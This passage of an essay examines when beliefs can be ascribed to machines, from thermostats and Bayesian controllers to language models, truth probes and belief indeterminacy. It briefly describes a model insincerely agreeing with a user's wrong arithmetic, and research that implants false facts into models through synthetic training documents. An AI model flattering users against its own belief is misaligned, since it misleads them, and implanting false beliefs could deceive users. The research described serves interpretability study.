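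A maintainer can test these hypotheses without reading much of the code. She can raise the user's quota, ask him to submit the program again, or have him try one that only prints "hello" and needs no special resources. If none of these works, she can have him try again when no one else is using the system. A system that serves whoever has waited longest will then run his program even if it believes he had a turn a moment ago. If the program runs, she should check how the system keeps track of turns.

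She still doesn't know how it does so. It might record the time of each user's last turn, and a fault might keep resetting his to the present. Or it might hold the users in a queue and repeatedly send him to the back. The sentence "He has just run" fits both designs, so it is useful before she finds out which one the system uses.

Even when a program stores sentences, an observer can't find out what it believes by reading its memory as though it were English. McCarthy worried that his criteria might equally approve a set of beliefs entirely different from the stored sentences. Suppose an airline program stores the sentence "Flight 12 leaves at 9:00", but every process that reads a time adds an hour, because a programmer mixed up two time zones. The program tells travellers that the flight leaves at ten and keeps check-in open until half past nine. A belief predicate that ascribes "Flight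 12 leaves at 10:00" explains both behaviours, while one copied from memory explains neither, because "9:00" is in effect this program's way of writing ten o'clock.

### Knowledge as what a state rules out

In the 1980s computer scientists developed a definition of knowledge that doesn't mention stored sentences at all. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses used it for networks of computers that exchange messages, and Stanley Rosenschein used it for robots, in what he called situated automata theory. A machine's local state is whatever is recorded inside it. A situation settles the machine's local state and everything relevant outside it. The machine knows p in a situation if and only if p is true in every possible situation in which the machine has the same local state. If W is the set of possible situations and s(w) is the machine's local state in situation w, then

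the machine knows p in w if and only if p is true in every w′ in W for which s(w′) = s(w).

If a temperature sensor that is always accurate to within one degree reads 71 °F, the room could be anywhere from 70 to 72. The sensor knows that the room is at 70 or above, because that is true at every temperature in that range. It doesn't know that the room is at 71, even if it is.

McCarthy's thermostat knows less than its sensor because it has only three states. State s₃ covers every reading from 71 up, so in s₃ the thermostat knows only that the room is at 70 or above. If "too hot" means 71 or above, the thermostat never knows that the room is too hot, even at 80 °F, although McCarthy's table ascribes that belief to it. An engineer could give it this knowledge by making it enter s₃ only at readings of 72 or above.

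Knowledge of this kind can't be false, because the actual situation is one of those in which the machine has its present state, so anything true in all of them is actually true. The machine also knows every logical consequence of what it knows, because if p is true in all the situations and q follows from p, then q is true in all of them too. The sensor therefore knows that 1,001 = 7 × 11 × 13, as it would on Stalnaker's account. It also knows what it knows. In every situation where it reads 71, it knows that the room is at 70 or above, so by the same definition it knows that it knows this.

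These results are odd for a sensor, but they don't matter much for Halpern and Moses's purpose. Suppose one computer sends another a message, and messages sometimes get lost. The sender's local state is the same whether or not the message arrived, so the sender doesn't know that it arrived. If the second computer's reply gets through, the sender knows, but the second computer doesn't know whether its reply arrived. Halpern and Moses proved that no number of messages over such a link can produce common knowledge, in which both computers know something, both know that both know it, and so on without end. A designer can use this result to avoid looking for a protocol that can't exist. The definition of knowledge depends on what a local state rules out, not on what the computer could work out from it, which is an advantage in a proof of impossibility.

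The definition is less useful for mistakes, because nobody can use it to say that a candle under the sensor has fooled the thermostat. If such a candle is possible, a reading of 80 is compatible with a room at 66, and under the definition the sensor knows almost nothing. If the designer rules candles out, the candle situation isn't in W and the definition doesn't apply to it.

Nir Friedman and Halpern dealt with this in the 1990s by ranking situations according to plausibility. A machine believes p if p is true in the most plausible situations compatible with its local state. When the sensor reads 80, the most plausible situations have no candle and a room between 79 and 81, so the machine believes that the room is at 79 or above. That belief can be false if there is a candle in the room. If the designer adds a flame detector and it goes off, the machine's local state changes and rules out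 the situations without a flame. The room could now have almost any temperature, so the machine no longer believes that it is at 79 or above. McCarthy wanted a good belief predicate to produce reasonable changes like this one, which follows from the definition.

Anything that believes something in this sense still believes everything that follows from it. The beliefs an observer ascribes also depend on where the ranking comes from. Candles under thermostats are rare in houses, but they may be common in a school where the pupils have discovered that a candle fools the thermostat. An observer who uses the school's ranking won't ascribe the belief that the room is hot, although the thermostat is the same.

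### Machines whose states change as beliefs should

One can replace the ranking with probabilities. Bayes' rule describes how someone's probabilities should change when she gets new evidence, and a physical process might change in the same way. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, defined when an observer may treat a machine's states as beliefs of this kind. The observer chooses a hidden variable, a model of how it produces the machine's inputs, and a map that assigns each machine state probabilities for the variable's values. This interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, the map assigns that state the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives from the old probabilities and the input.

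One of their examples is a counter that goes up by one for each observation of one kind and down by one for each of the other. Suppose the observations are tosses of a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and that the two are equally likely at first. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads and each tail halves them, so when the counter is at d, the odds are 2ᵈ to 1. The probability that the coin favours heads is then 2/3 at d = 1, 4/5 at d = 2 and 8/9 at d = 3. If the counter is at 1 and the coin lands heads, Bayes' rule gives odds of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 to 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, which is a probability of 4/5. The counter moves to 2, the state to which the observer assigned 4/5.

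The counter contains no fractions and no coin. There need not be a coin outside it either, because the definition mentions only the machine's own changes of state. If a child is pressing the two buttons without tossing a coin, the counter's beliefs are consistent but wrong. The definition does rule out some interpretations, though. Virgo and colleagues proved that if a machine has finitely many states and might jump from any state to any other, whatever the input, its only consistent interpretations assign the same beliefs to every state, so an observer learns nothing from them. For other machines, she can check a proposed interpretation by measuring how the machine changes.

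Later work has extended the idea from machines that only observe, like the counter, to machines that act. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem in a paper whose title claimed that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues pointed out that the proof covers only regulators that aren't unnecessarily complex. They proved instead that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having beliefs about its environment.

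A small heating controller illustrates the proof. Suppose the room gains one degree a minute when the heat is on and loses one when it is off. The controller switches off when its sensor reads 71, switches on at 69, and otherwise does nothing. Starting from a cool room, it goes through these situations again and again:

| Heat now | Room now | Room a minute later | Heat then |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | 69 °F | 70 °F | on |
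| on | 70 °F | 71 °F | off |
| off | 71 °F | 70 °F | off |
| off | 70 °F | 69 °F | on |

We call the set of these four situations R. Situations in R lead only to situations in R, and if the observer counts any temperature from 65 to 75 as good, every situation in R is good. A controller is a good regulator if there is at least one set like this. In a given state, it believes that the room is at one of the temperatures that occur with that state in R. With the heat on, it believes that the room is at 69 or 70, and with the heat off, that the room is at 70 or 71. These beliefs also change as they should. If the controller is heating and its sensor then reads 71, a perfect reasoner would conclude that the room is at exactly 71. The controller switches off and believes only that the room is at 70 or 71, which the definition allows because believers may forget.

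This is very close to the Halpern and Moses definition, with R as the set of possible situations, except that the room can leave R. If someone opens a window and the temperature falls to 60 with the heat on, the controller still wrongly believes that the room is at 69 or 70.

In the newer account, every situation in R is good, so a controller that is good at its job never believes that the room is outside the good range. McCarthy's thermostat calls for heat because it believes that the room is too cold. An observer who adopts the newer account, with 65 to 75 as the good range, would instead have to say that the controller heats the room to stop it from becoming too cold.

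The theorem also covers a doorstop, which has one state and so one unchanging belief. Virgo and colleagues doubt that anyone should take that belief seriously. McCarthy could exclude the doorstop, because he allowed an ascription only if it distinguished a machine's present state from others. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) had already connected such interpretations with a principle of control theory, but it assumed that the controller can observe everything about what it controls. The newer theorem, like the heating controller example, doesn't need that assumption.

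In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) start from behaviour instead of internal states and ascribe beliefs and goals together. Their ascription describes an environment that the system supposedly takes itself to be in and an event that counts as success. It fits if the system's behaviour maximises the probability that this event happens at least once. They proved that every system fits some such ascription and that most fit several. Every system fits at least one because a goal that the system will achieve whatever it does fits any behaviour, including a stone's.

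McGregor and colleagues let the ascribed beliefs change by Bayes' rule on the assumption that the system has not yet succeeded. Suppose a robot posts copies of a letter so that at least one will arrive, each copy has an even chance of arriving, and the robot never hears back. After ten copies, an onlooker would be 99.9% sure that one had arrived. The robot should still behave as though none had, because if one has, nothing it does now makes any difference. This example shows that McCarthy's criterion of rational action, used alone, can lead an observer to ascribe an almost certainly false belief to a robot that is acting sensibly. McGregor and colleagues also show how to construct a different ascription for the same behaviour, in which the beliefs change in the ordinary way.

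One can also work in the opposite direction, starting with a hidden process and building a machine that would have the right beliefs about it. Baltieri and Virgo (2026), in *Bayesian updates from coalgebraic determinisation*, showed that a standard construction from the theory of automata does this. In its simplest form, the construction takes a machine whose next state isn't fixed and replaces it with one that keeps track of all the states the original could be in. The usual version for probabilities tracks only how likely each output is at each moment. If a coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, this version gives heads a probability of 1/2 on every toss, even though the first toss reveals how the rest will land. Baltieri and Virgo applied the same construction to a different type of machine and got one that learns from each output.

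*Belief-State Engine* (2026) applies this kind of machine to language models. It sets out four axioms that an agent's internal state must meet for its beliefs to be consistent in a task where it can't see everything, and proves that the probabilities given by Bayes' rule are the coarsest state that meets them. It then connects a component that tracks these probabilities to a language model that plans. An observer can read the system's beliefs from this component, but it is harder to read beliefs from a language model on its own.

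### What a language model says

A large language model is a neural network with billions of weights. Its developers train it to predict how a text continues, one word or part of a word at a time, and usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. It produces fluent sentences, but nobody has found a list of sentences in it that serve as its beliefs. It resembles Network A in this respect, which used 73 numbers to classify statements about dogs and fish as true or false.

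The observer has to supply all the sentences for thermostats and apes, but a language model produces its own, so McCarthy's criterion for assertions seems to suit it. If a model outputs "Canberra is the capital of Australia", the observer should ascribe that belief unless she is ascribing a goal that involves lying. But a user can ask the same model to play a quiz contestant who gets everything wrong, and it will output "Sydney". The model isn't lying, any more than an actor is. McCarthy's criterion applies to sentences that one can interpret as assertions, so the observer first has to decide which of the model's sentences are assertions.

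Other cases need McCarthy's exception for lying. Suppose a user insists that 7 × 8 = 54 and the model agrees. It may have changed its belief, or it may still believe that the answer is 56 and have a goal of pleasing the user. The observer can ask it in the same conversation for the price of eight tickets at $7 each. If it answers $56, the second explanation is better, and its agreement was insincere in McCarthy's sense.

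*Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2025) states the usual objection to ascribing beliefs on this basis, that a model may give inconsistent answers to different users or to different wordings of a question. The reply depends partly on what we include in the model's state, s. The weights are the same in every conversation, but the text of the conversation also affects what the model does next, so s should include both. Two users who get different answers may then be dealing with different states. This removes the contradiction, but if a model's answer about Australia depends on whether the question ends with a question mark, the observer has to ascribe beliefs that change for no reason, and the predicate does badly on reasonable change. One can measure how often a model's answers change in this way.

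The beliefs that language models state can also help to predict what they do. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) tested agents built on language models in medicine, elections and geopolitics. The agents first stated their prior beliefs, and consistently rated manipulation as more likely in a Venezuelan election than in an American one. They then analysed identical numbers under different descriptions, and their conclusions varied substantially with the description. The difference between conclusions was largest in medicine, where their prior beliefs were also far apart.

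Recording the agents' stated beliefs would have given an observer some warning of this, which counts in favour of treating such statements as assertions. The agents may still have been reasoning well. Suppose the data are three times as likely if there was manipulation as if there wasn't. Someone who starts 50% sure of manipulation should end up 75% sure, and someone who starts at 10% should end up at 25%. Bayes' rule requires people with different priors to draw different conclusions from the same data. The agents would be at fault if their prior beliefs also shifted their estimates of what the data themselves showed.

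Some agents store sentences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe the inhabitants of Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant has a memory stream, a file of English sentences about what it has observed. The program uses a language model to score these memories for importance, draw general conclusions from them and plan the inhabitant's day. One inhabitant, whose initial description included the goal of giving a Valentine's Day party, went round the town inviting everyone and asking what they would like to do there. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the best candidate for an inhabitant's belief that P is a sentence in its memory stream that means P. They conclude that such agents have beliefs both on theories that identify belief with dispositions to behave and on theories that identify it with what an interpreter would ascribe.

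These agents are close to the reasoning program that McCarthy had wanted to build, and they raise his worry in a new form. Suppose an agent's memory stream contains "The café is open until midnight", but its language model, trained on descriptions of thousands of cafés, plans every evening as though this one closed at eight. An observer who read the file would ascribe a different belief to the agent than one who watched its behaviour. Unlike the airline program, the agent also draws on information in the language model that nobody wrote into its file, and an observer has to study the model to find out what that information is.

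### Looking for truth inside the network

When a language model processes a sentence, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. Several groups have tried to find out from the activations whether the model takes the sentence to be true. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a much smaller network, called a probe, on activations from sentences labelled true or false. On new sentences, half of them true, the probe was right 71% to 83% of the time, depending on the language model.

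Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a method in 2022 that needs no labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. The probe gives a probability p⁺ to a statement and p⁻ to its negation, and training minimises

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

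Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested both methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) and found that they failed in basic ways. Probes trained with labels on ordinary statements did badly on the same kind of statement with a "not" in it. Such a probe might have learned to recognise words that go together, such as "Paris" and "France", instead of truth. It would then classify "Paris is not in France" as true. The method without labels sometimes produced probes that met its mathematical goal but separated true from false poorly. They explained that truth isn't the only property that a statement has exactly when its negation lacks it. Being what most people would say, for example, comes close enough to meet the goal.

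Later work has superseded some of these results. Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler reported in *Truth is Universal* (2024) that the activations of several models contain two directions related to truth. One separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain a negation. The other also separates them, but reverses when the statement is negated. A probe trained only on statements without negation picks up a mixture of the two, which explains why it fails on negated ones. A detector that used both directions was correct about 94% of the time.

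Even a perfect detector of this kind would not establish what a model believes, because researchers choose the labels and the probe learns to find whatever matches them. If a model falsely believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a probe that correctly labels "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as false has missed that belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four standards, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), for deciding when something inside a model deserves to be treated as a representation of belief:

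- Accuracy: on matters that the model should know about, what it represents as true mostly is true.
- Coherence: the representations fit together logically, so that the model doesn't represent both a statement and its negation as true.
- Uniformity: the model represents truth in the same way across different subjects, such as cities and chemistry.
- Use: the model's output depends on the representation.

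Coherence and use correspond to the consistency, obvious consequences and rational action that McCarthy asked for. Uniformity only loosely resembles his preference for predicates that cover a family of machines. Accuracy has no counterpart in his account, since he thought a good belief predicate could ascribe any number of false beliefs. Requiring accuracy makes sense for Herrmann and Levinstein because they are looking for a mechanism, and a set of activations that was right only about half the time would be a poor candidate for the place where a model tracks the truth.

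A probe alone can't meet the standard of use, because a model may contain information that it doesn't use, just as the climate controller didn't use its sales brochure. Testing for use requires changing the model's activations. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark shifted a model's activations along the direction they had identified with truth, and the model then treated false statements as true and true ones as false.

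In *Propositional Interpretability in AI* (2025), David Chalmers argued that researchers should go beyond checking single statements and interpret AI systems in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be cooler. He considers the central challenge to be "thought logging", which is building a system that records all the relevant attitudes of an AI system over time. In McCarthy's terms, the belief entries in such a log would list Bel(s) for each successive state.

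Chalmers considered several existing methods and found limits in all of them. Probes find only what a researcher thinks to look for. Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations into many features without being told what to look for, but these features mostly represent concepts rather than whole propositions. An observer who knows that a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is active can't tell from this whether the model believes that the bridge is closed, wonders whether it is, or is writing a poem about it. A model's written reasoning contains whole propositions, but it may leave out what actually determined the answer. A thought log would also need a language, and the observer would still have to choose one under Chalmers's challenge.

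### Facts implanted by training

An observer testing a belief predicate would like to know in advance what the system believes. With a language model, she can come close to this by giving it a belief herself. Rowan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic described a way to do this in 2025. They write an account of a world in which some false statement is true, have a language model generate many varied documents from that world, such as news articles and textbook passages, and train the target model on them. No one marks the statement as important or tells the model to assert it.

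In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Stewart Slocum, Wang and colleagues used three kinds of test to measure how deeply models believe such facts. They tested whether a model applies the fact where nobody has mentioned it, for example in rough numerical estimates several steps removed from it. They also tested whether the model sticks to the fact when challenged or asked to examine its own answer. Finally, they used probes to see whether the model represents the fact in the same way as things it learned in ordinary training.

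A model that has only learned to repeat the false claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, instead of the square, will give that claim when asked about the law of gravity. To pass the first kind of test, it must also answer that gravity falls to an eighth when the distance doubles, although the true answer is a quarter. A model that gives the cube law and then answers "a quarter" satisfies McCarthy's criterion for assertions but fails his criterion of obvious consequences.

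Slocum and colleagues compared training a model on documents with two methods that take less computation: stating a fact in the prompt and directly editing a small part of the network. Neither of these produced robust beliefs. Training on documents often did, and the implanted facts then behaved much like the model's genuine knowledge. The training worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge about the world. Models more readily stopped asserting those claims when challenged, and probes could distinguish them from things the model learned normally.

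This exception is roughly what Davidson would have expected, because he held that a belief depends on its place in a dense network of other beliefs. A model trained on thousands of texts about orbits and tides has learned a lot that conflicts with a cube law, but very little that conflicts with a made-up detail about a minor event. The researchers know which belief they added, as with the extra proposition that Network B learned, although they added it by adjusting weights throughout the model.

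The three tests don't always give the same result, so there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether a model believes a fact that was only partly implanted. An observer could treat this case as Schwitzgebel treats the man who knows where his keys are but searches the bedroom anyway. If the model holds to the fact until someone challenges it, she could also restrict s, ascribing the belief only in the states before the challenge, though she would then have to admit that a question was enough to remove it.

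### Granting beliefs and withholding them

List thinks that we have good reasons to treat many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires, because explanations that mention only their algorithms leave out what they can do. He takes the success of explanations in terms of beliefs and desires as evidence that a system has beliefs, whereas Dennett thinks that having beliefs consists in being explainable in this way. List draws on Levinstein and Herrmann, who called it a "very live possibility" that language models have beliefs. They respond to the complaint that a model merely produces likely words. Someone planning a trip from Prague to Toronto does better with an accurate picture of the world, and so might a system whose only task is to predict the next word of a text about such a trip. Training for prediction could then produce beliefs as a by-product. List also cites Wes Gurnee and Max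 Tegmark, who found in 2023 that single units in language models reliably encode where places are and when events happened.

Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, objects that people usually speak loosely when they ascribe beliefs to programs. People said that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, believed that certain moves were best, although in Bridewell's view nothing in its structure corresponds to a belief. He accepts that Lee could only predict its moves by asking what a rational opponent would do. But he complains that readers must guess how far the words apply, and that they guess wrongly.

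Bridewell is also dissatisfied with programs that have a component labelled "belief". Someone who believes that a toaster is plugged in will be surprised if the bread comes out untoasted, and a programmer can easily connect a "belief" to a "surprise". But a person's belief also comes with a degree of conviction, affects her mood and supports other beliefs. Bridewell thinks it premature to say that a program with only the connection to surprise has beliefs in the ordinary sense.

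McCarthy could agree with much of this, since he proposed to ascribe mental qualities one at a time and to say which ones. Bridewell's example of AlphaGo is also weaker than it looks, because the program contained a network that estimated the chance of winning from any position. These estimates are much less than a person's belief that she is winning, but they changed with the position, and the program used them to choose its moves. Bridewell's point about misleading readers still holds. Someone who hears that a model "believes" a medicine is safe may assume that it would be alarmed to learn otherwise, and the belief predicate gives her no reason to think so.

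The computer scientist Murray Shanahan raised a different objection in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He argued that a model on its own only predicts how text continues. In his view, a system has beliefs about the world only if it can check them against the world and revise them, which a model on its own cannot do. He allowed that a larger system containing a language model might come closer to having beliefs, for instance if it had a camera and could act.

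This objection applies to fewer systems than it did in 2022, because developers now routinely connect language models to tools. An agent that writes a program, runs it, sees it fail and corrects the mistake has checked its belief that the program works. It can check its belief that Wellington won at Waterloo only by consulting more texts, but the same is true of most people. Shanahan therefore needs to explain why people's ability to check other things, such as whether it is raining, makes a difference to their belief about Waterloo, and why an agent's ability to run programs makes no difference to its belief.

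## Whether more than one ascription fits

Two observers can agree that a system has beliefs and still disagree about what they are. McCarthy left his criteria for a good belief predicate rather vague, and acknowledged in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that this would be bad if widely different ascriptions could all meet them. He thought this probably didn't happen for systems of practical interest. If it did, he argued, we would notice ambiguities we couldn't resolve when ascribing beliefs to people we know.

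### Cryptograms with two solutions

McCarthy compared finding B to solving a cryptogram. In the simplest kind, the writer replaces each letter with another one throughout the message, and the solver guesses the replacements until a sensible message appears. The solver can't prove that the solution is the only one, but people almost never find two unless the cryptogram is very short. In this comparison, β is the general idea of a cipher and B is the particular cipher.

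The longer a cryptogram is, the less likely it is to have a wrong solution that makes sense. There are 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, ways to rearrange the alphabet. By a common estimate, only about one in 9ⁿ strings of n letters is sensible English. Since 9²⁸ is about 5 × 10²⁶, a cryptogram of 28 letters has roughly one wrong solution that makes sense by chance. For 100 letters, the chance of such a solution is less than 1 in 10⁶⁸.

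McCarthy (1986) returned to the comparison in a letter to Dennett. He said that double interpretations are rare and arise only when a problem has some symmetry, though a minor detail may also remain open. He knew of two cryptograms with two sensible solutions and challenged Dennett to find the second solution of each. One was the 30-letter sentence "Le prisonnier est mort, il n'a rien dit" ("The prisoner is dead, he said nothing"). The letter m occurs only once and f doesn't occur at all, so a solver could just as well read "fort" for "mort", which makes the prisoner strong instead of dead.

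McCarthy cited Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, for the claim that a cipher is unlikely to have a second solution when the key is substantially shorter than the information in the message. If the key is random, used only once and as long as the message, the same five letters can mean "heats" under one key and "cools" under another, and no amount of text will show which is right. A belief predicate B that an observer fills in cell by cell, with no rule connecting the cells, is like such a key. The analogy therefore supports McCarthy only if B follows a rule much shorter than the behaviour it explains. His preference for economy tends to favour such rules, but he measured economy by the number of beliefs and how much they change, not by the length of the rule.

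### Exchanging "too hot" and "too cold"

A thermostat has the kind of symmetry McCarthy had in mind. An observer who swapped "too hot" and "too cold" for a thermostat set to 70 °F could still explain its calls for heat by giving it the goal of driving the room away from the set temperature. With that goal, the swapped table covers all three states.

| Room | What the thermostat does | Original beliefs, goal of an OK room | Exchanged beliefs, goal of driving the room away |
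|---|---|---|---|
| 69 °F or below | calls for heat | "too cold", so heat helps | "too hot", so heat drives it further away |
| between 69 and 71 °F | nothing | "OK", so no action is needed | "OK", so it should act but doesn't |
| 71 °F or above | turns the heat off | "too hot", so this helps | "too cold", so this drives it further away |

The exchange fails only in the middle state, where the thermostat leaves the furnace as it is. Suppose it is 70 °F outside and the heat is off. The room stays at 70 all day and the thermostat does nothing, although a device that wanted the room away from 70 would call for heat. Doing nothing could be defended in the more usual case, where the room is already getting warmer or cooler, but this one case is enough to rule out the exchange under McCarthy's criterion of rational action.

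*The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy* (McCarthy, 2006) describes a simpler thermostat with no middle state, whose only possible beliefs are that the room is too hot and that it is too cold. Suppose it turns the heat on below 70 °F and off at 70 °F or above. After the exchange, everything it does is still rational given its goal. Both belief predicates are consistent and ascribe one belief per state, so neither consistency nor economy favours one over the other.

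The criterion of reasonable change can rule out an ascription that exchanges the beliefs "too hot" and "too cold". If the thermostat heats a room that it believes is too hot, it should expect the room to get hotter, but it always ends up believing that the room is too cold. The exchanged beliefs also don't follow from observation, since cold air on the sensor produces the belief "too hot". A good predicate may ascribe some false beliefs, as when someone holds a candle under the sensor, but the exchanged beliefs would be false whenever the device was working normally.

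A more thorough exchange avoids the first of these problems. The observer keeps the original goal of a comfortable room, but says that the thermostat also believes that the furnace cools rooms. On this account, the thermostat turns the furnace on when it believes the room is too hot, in order to cool it, and turns the furnace off when it believes the room is too cold. This also works for the thermostat with a middle state, because an OK room needs no action. The ascribed beliefs, goal and actions are consistent with one another, and only the connection with the actual temperature shows that the observer has used the wrong words.

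### The same choices from different beliefs

Beliefs and goals can also compensate for each other without a complete exchange. In decision theory, a rational agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which she calculates by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome (its value to her) by its probability and adding the results. An observer who sees only her choices learns about these products, not about the probabilities and utilities separately.

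Suppose two controllers must each decide whether to heat a room that is either cold or warm. Leaving the heat off has a utility of 0 in both cases.

| | Room is cold | Room is warm | Expected utility of heating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First controller: probability | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| First controller: utility of heating | 10 | −20 | |
| First controller: product | 8 | −4 | 4 |
| Second controller: probability | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
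| Second controller: utility of heating | 40 | −5 | |
| Second controller: product | 8 | −4 | 4 |

Both controllers turn on the heat. The first thinks that the room is probably cold, while the second thinks that it is probably warm but cares much more about a cold room than about wasted fuel. In general, if p(i) and u(i) are the probability and utility for state i, one can choose any other probabilities q(i), as long as none is zero, and set

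u′(i) = u(i) × p(i)/q(i).

Then q(i)u′(i) = p(i)u(i), so the expected utilities stay the same. Doing this for every available act leaves all the choices unchanged.

New evidence doesn't distinguish the two controllers either. Suppose a sensor gives a reading that is three times as likely in a warm room as in a cold one. By Bayes' rule, the first controller's probability that the room is cold falls from 0.8 to about 0.57, and the second's falls from 0.2 to about 0.08. The expected utility of heating is now about −2.9 for the first and −1.5 for the second, so both leave the heat off. The evidence multiplies corresponding products of probability and utility by the same factors in both controllers, and dividing by the overall probability of the reading changes only the scale.

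Finding the number 0.8 in the controller's memory wouldn't settle the matter either. Taken at face value, it represents odds of 4 to 1 that the room is cold. But an observer could divide all the stored odds by 16, which turns 4 to 1 into 1 to 4, and adjust the utilities to match. An observer can't always take stored numbers at face value. In the airline program, for example, "9:00" meant ten o'clock.

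### Interpreting Karl from the physical facts

Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, asked how an interpreter who knew all the physical facts about a man called Karl, and nothing else, could work out his beliefs, desires and meanings. He proposed several constraints on her answer. The Rationalization Principle requires her to ascribe beliefs and desires that make Karl's behaviour rational according to decision theory. Both sets of probabilities and utilities in the example do this for the controller's behaviour. The Principle of Charity requires her to ascribe beliefs that are reasonable given Karl's evidence. Most of the other constraints concern his language, so they don't apply to a thermostat.

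If the room is cold four times out of five when the controller is in this state, charity favours ascribing to the controller the belief that the probability of cold is 0.8, because a reasonable believer with that record would think so. Charity also rules out both exchanges for the thermostat, because they make it wrong about the room whenever its sensor works.

Charity is harder to apply to a person. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that Lewis's interpreter must already know what someone's evidence is about, and how likely she thought various things were before she got it. These are facts about her mind, but the interpreter was supposed to discover such facts from physical ones.

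In Davidson's version of charity, the interpreter first finds out which sentences a speaker holds true, and then assigns meanings that make as many of them as possible true. He hoped to use Richard Jeffrey's decision theory for the first step, by analysing the speaker's choices between sentences. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that these choices may fit two sets of probabilities. One gives a first sentence 0.6 and a second 0.4, and the other reverses these numbers. If holding a sentence true means giving it a probability above about 0.5, the interpreter can't tell which of the two sentences the speaker holds true, and so doesn't know which one the assigned meanings should try to make true.

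Some versions of decision theory yield a single set of probabilities. Jeffrey's does if, for everything a person considers, there is something she would like more. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people's preferences are like this. They argue that every existing theory either leaves beliefs undetermined, makes demands that ordinary people can't meet, or uses information that the interpreter couldn't get from physical facts.

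Lewis thought that any indeterminacy left by the right constraints would reflect real confusion in the person, such as a compulsive thief's confused desires. If more remained, he thought, we had not yet found all the constraints. Davidson accepted more indeterminacy and compared it to the choice between Fahrenheit and Centigrade. That comparison doesn't fit the controller, because the colder of two rooms is colder on both scales, while this room is more likely to be cold under one set of probabilities and more likely to be warm under the other.

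Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, wrote that he had stated the problem too individualistically, by considering Karl without others of his kind. The same correction helps with a faulty thermostat. Suppose a factory makes a thousand thermostats and wires one backwards, so that it calls for heat at 72 °F. Considered alone, it could be said to believe that the room is too cold. An observer who compares it with the other 999 will say that it correctly believes the room is too hot and sends the wrong message because of a wiring fault. McCarthy's preference for predicates that cover a family of machines supports the same answer.

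### Rabbits and rabbit parts

Quine thought that even complete evidence would fit more than one translation of a language. He imagined a linguist studying an unknown language whose speakers say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. She will naturally translate this as "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" would fit too, because wherever there is a rabbit there are undetached parts of one. Asking the speakers whether this gavagai is the same as that one wouldn't settle the matter, because she must first translate their word for "same", and she can translate it as "belongs to the same rabbit as". Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right.

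The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* calls this the argument from below and distinguishes it from an argument from above, which starts from the claim that all possible observations could fit more than one theory of the world. If a speaker's observations don't settle which theory she should hold, her reactions to them may not settle which theory a translator should ascribe to her.

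Quine's rabbit is a problem for McCarthy's analogy. A wrong key to a long cryptogram produces nonsense because the letters come out more or less at random. But "undetached rabbit part" comes from a short rule for replacing one translation with another, and the results are true in the same situations however long the linguist listens. Swapping "hot" and "cold" also follows a short rule. So length rules out accidental second solutions but may leave systematic ones, which are the symmetrical cases that McCarthy allowed.

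His point about our acquaintances is also weaker than it looks. If two schemes agree about everything people say and do, we would not notice any ambiguity, especially if everyone uses the same scheme. But that agreement also makes the rival scheme less worrying. A farmer who hears that his neighbour believes there are undetached rabbit parts in the lettuce will do the same thing as if he had heard that his neighbour believes there is a rabbit in it. On Stalnaker's account, the two reports even ascribe the same belief, since what the neighbour is said to believe is true in the same possible worlds in both cases.

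### Putnam's rock

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam made the stronger claim that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. Many researchers thought that having a mind meant implementing the right automaton. If Putnam was right, a rock would have every mind that something can have by implementing an automaton. *Computation, implementation, cognition* adds that a person's brain would then seem to have every possible mind at once.

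*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) illustrates the argument with an automaton that alternates between states A and B.

1. A rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it.
2. Divide the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven minutes, and let s₁ to s₇ be the rock's groups of physical states during those minutes.
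3. Let A stand for "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and B for "s₂ or s₄ or s₆".
4. The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton does.

An observer could add that in A the rock believes the room is too cold, and in B it believes the room is too hot. With a different grouping, the observer could ascribe almost any belief to the rock.

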